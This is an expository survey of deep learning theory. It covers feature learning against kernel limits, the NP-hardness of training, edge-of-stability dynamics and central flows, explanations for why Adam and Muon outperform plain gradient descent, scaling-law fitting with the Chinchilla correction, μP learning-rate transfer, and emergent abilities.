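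They measured the consequences in 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 student units. Test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. In a related experiment they varied the width, m. Wider students did badly on new data with the factor 1/√m, but with 1/m the test error stayed close to zero. The test favours feature learning because a student of the same form as the teacher can copy it exactly, whereas real data such as photographs are not generated by a three-unit network. But the experiment shows that two networks with the same architecture and the same perfect fit to the training data can differ greatly on new data just because of a scaling factor.

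Vyas and colleagues saw the same effect on real images. They made a convolutional network steadily wider, using the 1/√m scaling and 4,000 training examples. Its test error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

### When changing features provably helps

In a multi-index problem, the input has many dimensions, but the correct output depends on only a few directions in it. One example is the teacher network, whose output depends on 3 directions out of 100. A network in the rich regime can turn its hidden units towards the relevant directions, which leaves a much smaller problem to solve. A kernel has to divide its learnability among all the directions, relevant or not.

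In the XOR problem, each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. A fully connected network's tangent kernel does not change when the inputs are rotated, so it gives the same eigenvalue, and therefore the same learnability, to every product of two different values. There are d(d − 1)/2 such products, and their learnabilities can't add up to more than the number of training examples. When d is 1,000, there are 499,500 products, so reaching a learnability of 0.5 for any one of them takes at least 249,750 examples. With fewer examples, the expected squared error can't fall below 0.25.

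In 2024 Margalit Glasgow proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, trained by gradient descent on small batches, can solve the problem with a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. If the number of inputs increases tenfold, the kernel therefore needs about 100 times as many examples, while the network needs little more than 10 times as many. The proof leaves some constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a network would need with 1,000 inputs.

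Simon and colleagues list similar theorems for other multi-index problems, mostly with Gaussian inputs. For some of these, methods from statistical physics also give the exact error of the best possible learner, so theorists can calculate how far gradient descent falls short of it. Other teams have solved networks with a square activation function instead of a ReLU, networks that learn modular arithmetic, and simplified versions of attention. Each solution depends on special features of its problem, and Simon and colleagues concede that no general framework connects them.

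The advantage over kernels also depends on the target. A network can only turn its units towards a direction if that direction has some early effect on the gradient, and earlier work found that higher-degree polynomials take more examples or more training steps to learn. A kernel needs exponentially many examples to learn parity, the product of all d inputs. With 21 inputs, reaching a squared error of 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible input combinations. But parity is hard for many other methods too, so a kernel's failure on it is weak evidence in favor of networks.

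### Are real networks nearly infinite?

Real networks have finite width, but many theorists believe this hardly matters, just as a weather model can forecast well even though it divides continuous air into small boxes. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. If so, making a network bigger would improve it mainly by reducing the approximation error. They say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

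The best direct test comes from *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), which compared networks of different widths in the rich regime. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, this agreement lasted throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, differences between widths grew as training went on.

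Part of the difference came from random variation in the starting weights. This variation shrank in proportion to the width, and averaging several networks could remove it. The rest was systematic, since an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Both findings fit the hypothesis, because the finite networks were worse versions of the infinite one. But the growing differences on harder tasks mean that the infinite network may be a poor guide to a language model at the end of its training, which is when people use it.

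According to Simon and colleagues, evidence of a general benefit from finite size that can't be achieved in any other way would refute the hypothesis. The worse performance of very wide networks on images isn't such evidence, because those networks were approaching the lazy limit, and an infinitely wide network in the rich regime can also learn features. That is a fair answer, but it shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a theorist can suggest that someone took the wrong limit whenever a finite network beats an infinite one. The hypothesis would be easier to test if theorists named the limit before running the experiment.

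It is also unclear how wide is wide enough. Imbue (2026), the company where Jamie Simon works, describes infinite-width approximations as meaningful at widths of about 10,000. At that width, with the factor 1/√m, each unit's contribution would change by about 1%. But Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence with kernels applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and in practice the width is nearly always much smaller. Whether 10,000 units are enough therefore depends on the size of the dataset. This is one reason some theorists let width and data grow together at a fixed ratio. An infinite network can fit all of a fixed dataset, so it can't be used to study how loss depends on model size.

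Theorists can also study the limit in which the number of layers, L, goes to infinity. In most modern networks, each layer adds something to a running signal, which can grow out of control in a very deep network unless the contributions are scaled down. One option is to multiply each contribution by 1/L. In a 100-layer network, each layer then adds about 0.01, and the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer. The other option is to multiply by 1/√L, so that each layer adds about 0.1. Random contributions of that size partly cancel and add up to about 1, and the signal wanders randomly. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the two choices led to qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures such as transformers, and they consider it unclear which limit matters more.

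Transformers complicate this because they can grow in several other ways. An attention layer can have more heads (copies of the attention calculation that run side by side), larger heads or a longer text to process. Some models also divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text, so the number and size of the experts can grow. Theorists have studied several of these limits, but the result may depend on which quantities grow together and how fast.

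### The proved cases

*Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, which Telgarsky presented in 2025, lists open problems that show how far these results are from a working language model. The first is to find necessary and sufficient conditions for gradient descent to learn features. As a start, Telgarsky asks for a general way to show that a network needs fewer examples than its linearisation does.

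Glasgow's theorem does this for the product of two inputs, but the proof doesn't work with standard starting weights, or if the answer is the product of three inputs. The mean-field results that Telgarsky lists need special data, two layers and a modified form of gradient descent. Telgarsky lists the question as open for transformers and for practical fully connected networks, shallow or deep. Telgarsky also notes that the only general tool theorists had was the tangent kernel, which describes networks that don't learn features.

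A related problem is to describe the path gradient descent follows. In Telgarsky's plots of the two-input problem, the hidden units move along simple paths, much as the modes of a linear network do, which suggests that a general description might exist. Another proposal is to assume that gradient descent finds a good, simple solution in reasonable time and work out what follows, much as complexity theorists prove many results by assuming that P is not equal to NP. Theorists could then study what trained networks are like without first proving that training works.

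The list's proofs about transformers mostly concern what a transformer can compute with the right weights. In one task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, moves to the word that followed it, and repeats this k times. 2 + log₂k layers, rounded up, are enough for this, so a transformer with 6 layers can make 16 jumps. The proof that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k depends on an unproved assumption. Neither result guarantees that training will find the weights. Telgarsky points to experiments on that question, and to a 2025 study of why training may have to begin with easier versions of the task.

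## Why does gradient descent succeed in training networks?

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights by variants of gradient descent, but theorists can follow training exactly only in special cases, and there are good reasons to expect training to fail for ordinary networks. The loss isn't convex, so a method that only goes downhill could get stuck far above the lowest point. Finding the best weights is also NP-hard, even for tiny networks, so a fast method that worked in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, in scheduling and logic for example, for which none is known.

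### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three units, each with two possible outputs, has weights that fit a given set of examples. According to *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), finding the smallest squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU.

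Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that fitting a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with only two inputs, so the difficulty doesn't depend on having many inputs. They translated a logic puzzle into points on a plane. To fit the points, groups of four hidden units must each form a straight ridge in one of a few permitted directions, and each choice of direction stands for part of an answer to the puzzle. The network can fit all the points only if the puzzle has a solution.

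Real photographs aren't arranged like these puzzles. Unless P equals NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every dataset, but a method could fail on these puzzles and still work on nearly all the data people care about. Froese and Hertrich's proof also applies only to networks with fewer hidden units than data points. With at least as many units as points, the earlier construction with one bend before each example always gives an exact fit.

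Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any problem in NP. Their result holds even if every unit is linear, but their proof uses networks with chosen connections left out. A linear network with all its connections is one of the few kinds that theorists can solve. They also point out that their proof assumes exact arithmetic and an exact optimum, while engineers accept a low loss and round their numbers to 32 bits or fewer.

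So the hardness results don't predict failure in practice. They don't explain success either.

### What very wide networks guarantee

Convexity isn't the only property that stops gradient descent from getting stuck. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) proposes a weaker one, called the PL* condition:

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

Here μ is a positive constant and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The condition means the gradient can be small only where the loss is small, so there is nowhere to get stuck on the way down. With tiny steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

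*Fit without fear* (2021) explains that, for a squared-error loss, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. In the earlier example with two training points, the kernel had eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). If a network has fewer weights than examples, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition does not guarantee that the loss will shrink.

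The kernel changes during training, so a proof has to show that its smallest eigenvalue stays above zero throughout. Extreme width ensures this because the weights of a very wide network barely move. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proved that gradient descent on small batches can train very wide networks to 100% training accuracy in a reasonable number of steps. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

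But the required widths were impractically large. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) gives n^24 as an example of how they grow with the number of training examples, n, which is 10^24 for ten examples. The paper itself proves a result under a milder condition, and *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proves a guarantee that only requires the number of weights to grow in proportion to n, which is nearly the best possible rate. Language models usually train on many more tokens than they have weights, so even this guarantee probably doesn't cover them.

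The proofs based on extreme width mostly describe the lazy regime, in which networks don't learn features. Many of them also assume that the loss falls at every step, but experiments in 2021 showed that this is usually false for ordinary networks.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with step size η is stable on a quadratic loss when the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is below 2/η. A natural guess is that neural networks train successfully because their sharpness also stays below this threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested this guess in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by measuring sharpness throughout training. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples.

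With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously but stayed below the threshold of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose past the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, as the quadratic model predicts. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

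From here, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. This behavior is called the edge of stability, and the quadratic model fails to predict it. Under that model, the swings would keep growing. If the sharpness had stayed at 202, for example, each step would have multiplied the swing by −1.02, making it about 400 million times larger after 1,000 steps.

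Another experiment suggests that the learning rate limits the sharpness. The team trained at a rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. They also tried momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. For one common form with momentum β and learning rate η, the threshold on a quadratic is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there too.

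They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures with two different losses, and in a transformer trained on text. A badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain it. When they trained VGG, a standard image network, with steps small enough to avoid instability, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Always stable | Edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | below 0.0009 | 0.16 |
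| Threshold 2/η | above 2,227 | 12.5 |
| Steps to 99% training accuracy | at least 16,622 | 329 |

Keeping gradient descent stable would therefore make training at least 50 times slower. In tests, setting the learning rate to one over the current sharpness, as textbooks advise, also did worse than keeping it at one over the initial sharpness.

### How the swings limit the curvature

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings don't keep growing. A small example contains the whole mechanism. Take a loss with two weights, x and s:

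L(x, s) = ½sx² − s

In the x direction this is a quadratic valley with curvature s. The term −s makes the loss fall as s rises, so going downhill makes the valley steeper, which stands in for progressive sharpening. One step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηs)x  and  s → s + η(1 − ½x²)

With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. Starting from x = 0.5 and s = 20, the two weights go through a cycle:

| Step | Size of the swing in x | Curvature s |
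|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 20.8 |
| 17 | 1.45 | 21.2 |
| 26 | 2.97 | 19.7 |
| 33 | 1.32 | 18.4 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 18.8 |

At first x is small and the curvature s rises. Once s is above 20, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2, s starts to fall. After s drops below 20, the swings in x shrink, and when they are small enough, s rises again.

The swings to the left and right nearly cancel in the x direction but not in the s direction, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley.

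The same thing happens in a real network through the third derivatives of the loss, although sharpness there isn't a single weight. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the steepest direction, the gradient gains a term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each swing also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The usual theory misses this effect because it stops at second derivatives, which describe a valley whose curvature never changes.

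Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They tested their equations on a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. The predicted loss, sharpness and distance from that path closely matched the measurements. The measured swings settled to a steady size after a few cycles, as their full equations predicted.

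The theorem assumes that the sharpness would otherwise rise and that only one direction is unstable, and it covers a limited stretch of training. In practice, several directions usually reach the threshold one after another, and their swings affect each other, sometimes chaotically. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously explained why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, but only for a simple function built for the purpose.

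### Central flows

It may not be necessary to follow every swing. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged the swings out and derived a smooth path, the central flow, for what remains. With one unstable direction it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w stands for the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The last term is a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they required the penalty to cancel progressive sharpening exactly, so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. In the small example, s stays level only if x² averages 2, so σ² is 2. With several unstable directions, similar conditions determine the size of the swings in all of them. Below the threshold the penalty disappears and the flow simply goes downhill.

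The central flow explains how training makes progress even when the measured loss goes up. The loss along the flow never rises, and the measured loss is higher because the weights are on the walls of the valley instead of its floor. The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the speed but lowers the maximum sharpness from 200 to 100, which changes where the weights can go.

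Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training in six architectures, including a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Mamba, a newer design for sequences. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting problem. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow over long periods and moved much farther from a path without the penalty. In the vision transformer, one direction became unstable around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. Although the individual swings looked erratic, the flow correctly predicted their average size in each direction, even later when three directions were unstable.

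The theory matches experiments less closely at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLUs, whose sharp bends don't suit a theory based on derivatives. The match is also usually worse with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, than with squared error. The derivation isn't rigorous, so the evidence for the theory is mainly these experiments.

This is among the best predictive theories of realistic networks that deep learning has. It gives numerical predictions without any constant fitted to the training curve, and it can be used to predict the effect of changing the learning rate. But the ceiling of 2/η was already known from experiments, and the flow includes it as a condition. Calculating the flow also takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks, so the theory is useful for understanding what the learning rate does, but not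 for forecasting an expensive training run.

The theory doesn't use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network, so it can't explain how the penalty affects what the network learns. It also covers only full-batch training without momentum, while engineers train language models on small batches and nearly always with momentum. On small batches the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the learning rate, although higher learning rates and smaller batches do keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a smooth central path exists with small batches.

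### Why does sharpness rise?

Self-stabilisation explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises in the first place. It may rise partly because the weights in different layers are multiplied together. For example, a linear network with one weight per layer, all starting at 0.1, might have to learn to output 10 for an input of 1. With two layers and a squared-error loss, the sharpness rises from about 10 to 20 during training. With three layers it rises from about 1 to 65, because larger weights in two layers make the output much more sensitive to the weight in the third.

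This agrees with *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), which reports that sharpness rises more with deeper networks, more training data and larger batches. Theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists further results for simple models. But Simon and colleagues say there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks.

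Much remains to be proved. In October 2026, *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proved that sharpness rises past 2/η, but only in a very small ReLU network with a logistic loss, and for certain learning rates and starting weights. The curvature of a logistic loss depends on the margin, which measures how confidently right or wrong the network's prediction is for an example. The curvature is 0.25 at a margin of zero and only about 0.007 at a margin of 5 or −5. In the proof, the margins start far from zero and move towards it, which raises the curvature.

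That can't be the general cause, because the sharpness rises even with squared error, which has the same curvature at every margin. In ordinary classifiers, margins also tend to grow late in training, which makes the sharpness fall.

### Why are Adam and Muon faster?

Adam beats plain gradient descent by a larger margin on language models than on other tasks. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces much of this advantage to rare words.

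Word frequencies fall roughly in proportion to one over a word's rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this rule exactly, the most common word would make up about 9% of the text and the 10,000th about 0.0009%. Gradient descent works on the average loss, so the 10,000th word would have roughly a ten-thousandth as much influence on each step as the most common word. But words outside the top 1,000 would together make up about a third of the text, so learning them slowly keeps the average loss high. Adam largely removes this disadvantage by using a separate step size for each weight.

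Kunstner and colleagues found that with gradient descent, the loss on rare words fell more slowly than the loss on common ones. They reproduced the effect in image networks and even in linear models, so it doesn't depend on transformers or language. They also proved, for a simple model and very small steps, that gradient descent learns rare classes slowly, while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient does not. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't show that rare words account for the whole gap.

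Central flows suggest another reason. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When a weight swings, its gradients get larger, so RMSProp takes smaller steps in that weight. The swings also push the weights towards regions with lower curvature, where larger steps are safe. When the team removed this push from the flow, the weights entered sharper regions and training slowed. RMSProp's step sizes weren't ideal, and were sometimes worse than using the largest stable learning rate for every weight.

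The two explanations may be compatible. Kunstner's team showed that unequal word frequencies also make the curvature unequal, which is when separate step sizes should help. Noise from small batches is a less likely explanation, because Adam's advantage grows as batches get larger.

Muon is harder to explain because it also beats Adam, which already adjusts the step size for each weight. A layer's gradient is a matrix, usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal, so 100 and 1 would both become about 1. Adam rescales the matrix entry by entry, which can leave the strengths very unequal. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) links Muon's advantage to rare associations, much as Kunstner's team linked Adam's to rare words. It also describes a competing explanation, in which Adam corrects for unequal curvature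 and Muon for unequal gradients.

*Spectral Allocation* (2026) offers a newer explanation, but its experiments use Scion, a variant of Muon with different scaling and a different rule for the word-embedding weights. Some of the measured advantage could come from those differences.

Simon and colleagues still list the success of Adam and Muon among the field's open problems. A good theory would also have to explain why, in Wen and colleagues' comparison, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as models grew. Rare words alone don't obviously explain that, because larger models train on text with much the same word frequencies.

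## Which results can be predicted before a large model is trained?

Engineers usually get only one attempt at training a very large model, so they experiment on small ones and extrapolate. They can often forecast the large model's loss to within a percent or two, and they can reuse the best learning rate from a small model if they scale the network in the right way. They are much worse at forecasting scores on particular tasks, and they have only begun to forecast which behaviors a model will learn from reinforcement learning.

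### A formula for the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found scaling laws in which this loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation used for training. With plenty of data and long training, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

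Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. The five constants come from fitting the formula to the losses of already-trained models.

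Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated them as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The runs behind these numbers used models of up to about 16 billion weights. We can extrapolate to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was Hoffmann's test case, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens:

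L = 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000

The two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train. According to the formula, Chinchilla should have the lower loss despite being a quarter of Gopher's size, because Gopher was trained on too little data. Chinchilla did do better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

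### How much data for a model of a given size?

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradient. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes a total computation C of about 6ND operations, so on a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional computation (C) to increase model size (N) rather than training data (D), with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With a thousand times more computation, the model should be 155 times larger but be trained on only 6.5 times as much text. This advice influenced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of 32 for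 the same thousandfold increase in computation. Their model Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight.

They blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so the rate had hardly come down when the shorter runs were measured. The explanation was plausible, but nobody tested it properly for two years. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million weights and corrected one thing at a time. These are the exponents a in N ∝ C^a that they found on a large collection of web text:

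| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's settings) | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning rate's decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay at all | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the entire ideal training run for a small model. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's team had suspected as the cause, made little difference.

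All three real causes changed the exponent so much because they mainly affected the small models. A mistake that raised every loss by the same percentage would not have changed the slope of the fitted line, but one that affects only the small runs does. The resulting prediction error is greatest for the largest, most expensive model.

Hoffmann's paper had an error of its own. It estimated the best ratio of tokens to weights in three ways. At Chinchilla's scale, two of them gave about 20 tokens per weight, but the one based on the formula gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the runs from one of the paper's graphs and refitted the formula, leaving out five outliers. The refitted formula gave about 20, like the other two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them.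 The early stop also explained why the paper's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The mistake was hard to see because the wrong constants work well for small models:

| Weights | Tokens | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
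| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.806 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 |

### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, it used this fit, without any partial results from the run, to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was very accurate, but it published only a graph, without the constants or a figure for the error, so outsiders can't say how accurate it was.

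A forecast from particle physics is better documented. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and computation, then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards. The largest took 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

Even a small percentage error in predicted loss can matter. The formula puts Gopher's loss only 1.3% above Chinchilla's, although the two models differ fourfold in size, so an error of 1% may be too large for choosing between two good designs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million weights and tested it on models of up to 600 million. It describes the law as transferring "cleanly", but the typical error was about 8%, which is larger than the reduction in loss that Kaplan's team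 got from doubling a model's size. The test was hard, though, because some runs repeated their data up to 64 times.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) refitted 221 of Hoffmann's runs, all with at most 4 billion weights, and predicted the 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a curve that can bend on a logarithmic plot. On another family of models, a power law without the constant E underestimated the loss at 12 billion weights by 0.50, a very large error.

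Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Skaling* (2026) compares three rival formulas on two grids totalling 538 training runs. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the prediction from the final loss to the whole training curve. If every model gets the same number of tokens per weight, the loss halfway through training follows a power law with the same exponent as the loss at the end, so measurements taken during a run can help fit the law. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a recent survey which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and those built from small models were unreliable.

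### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

All these laws assume that each model was trained well, which requires a good learning rate at every size. When a network is scaled in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with its width, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose a hidden unit receives m values of size about 1, multiplies them by random starting weights of size about 1/√m, and adds the results. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width m. One step of Adam then changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, because Adam rescales each gradient. Each weight's gradient is its input times a number shared by the whole unit, so all the changes push the sum in the same direction, at least for the example that produced the gradient. The sum therefore changes by about ηm.

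| Width m | Change in the sum with η = 0.001 | Rate that keeps the change at 0.128 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.128 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 1.02 | 0.000125 |
| 4,096 | 4.10 | 0.000031 |

A layer that is 32 times wider needs a learning rate 32 times smaller. With the old rate, the changes made in the first training step would be much larger than the values the network started with.

Lowering the rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because at a 32nd of the old rate the embedding layer would hardly learn. That layer turns each token into a list of m numbers, and an Adam step changes each number by about η regardless of m. So no single rate suits every layer of a wide network, and the best compromise changes as the network grows.

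The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule. Its name refers to the aim of letting every layer change as much as possible without making the network's values grow without limit. With Adam, the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the network's width in the hidden layers and stays constant in the embeddings. The output layer gets a smaller scale. An attention score compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them in pairs and adding up the products. μP divides this score by d instead of the usual √d, because training makes the lists similar and the products stop cancelling. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the rules in 2021 using Yang's Tensor Programs, a formal language for describing a network's calculations, together with theorems on how each quantity behaves as the width goes to infinity.

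Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the practical consequence in *Tensor Programs V*. With ordinary scaling, the best learning rate for a transformer fell as its width grew from 128 to 8,192, but with μP it stayed nearly the same. They then tuned a small model and copied its settings to a large one without further tuning. With settings copied from a 13-million-weight model, BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, beat its published results. In a larger test, they tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

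Some developers have adopted the method. Cerebras, a chip company, trained language models of up to 2.7 billion weights with μP in 2023. In 2025 Meta said it had transferred settings between sizes of its Llama 4 models using a technique called MetaP, which sets the learning rate and starting weights for each layer. It didn't explain how MetaP related to μP. Most companies don't publish their settings, so outsiders don't know how common the method is. Simon and colleagues count hyperparameter transfer among the ways theory already helps practice, and it is probably the clearest case.

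The theorem behind learning-rate transfer explains less than the experiments seem to show. It guarantees that, over a fixed number of training steps, a network's behaviour approaches a limit as the network widens, so the best learning rate should eventually settle down. But it doesn't give the width at which this happens. The theorem allows the best rate at width m to exceed its limit by a fraction of 10/m or 10,000/m. At a width of 256, the first would be 4% above the limit and the second about 40 times the limit. Real networks evidently behave more like the first, but the proof doesn't show why. The theorem also assumes a fixed training length, whereas engineers train larger models for longer. It doesn't cover weight decay or dropout, whose best values depend on the amount of data, and Yang and colleagues did not expect those values to transfer.

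Two later studies cast doubt on the derivation's explanation of why μP works. Everett and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 27 billion weights and found that other ways of scaling a network also allowed transfer if each layer had a suitable learning rate. One of them did better than μP. Kosson and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment between updates and inputs and found that the assumption behind the factor of m above held only briefly at the start of training. After that, they found, updates stayed in proportion mostly because of weight decay, and μP acted mainly like an extra warm-up. If they are right, μP works partly for reasons other than those given in its derivation.

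### Scores on particular tasks

A lower loss means better predictions on average, but people want to know whether a model can do arithmetic or fix a program. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance, but scores rose sharply once models were large enough. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that they can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

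Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

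The loss improves steadily down the table, while the score stays close to zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Many of the jumps disappeared with smoother measures.

This explains many jumps well, but the jumps are still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A forecaster should therefore extrapolate the probability per token and calculate the score from that. This can fail on a multiple-choice test, where the model's answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 1% to 2% while that of a wrong one rises from 1.5% to 1.8%, the answer changes from wrong to right, and a forecaster who followed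 only the right option would have missed the change. Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that on some tasks models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with smooth measures.

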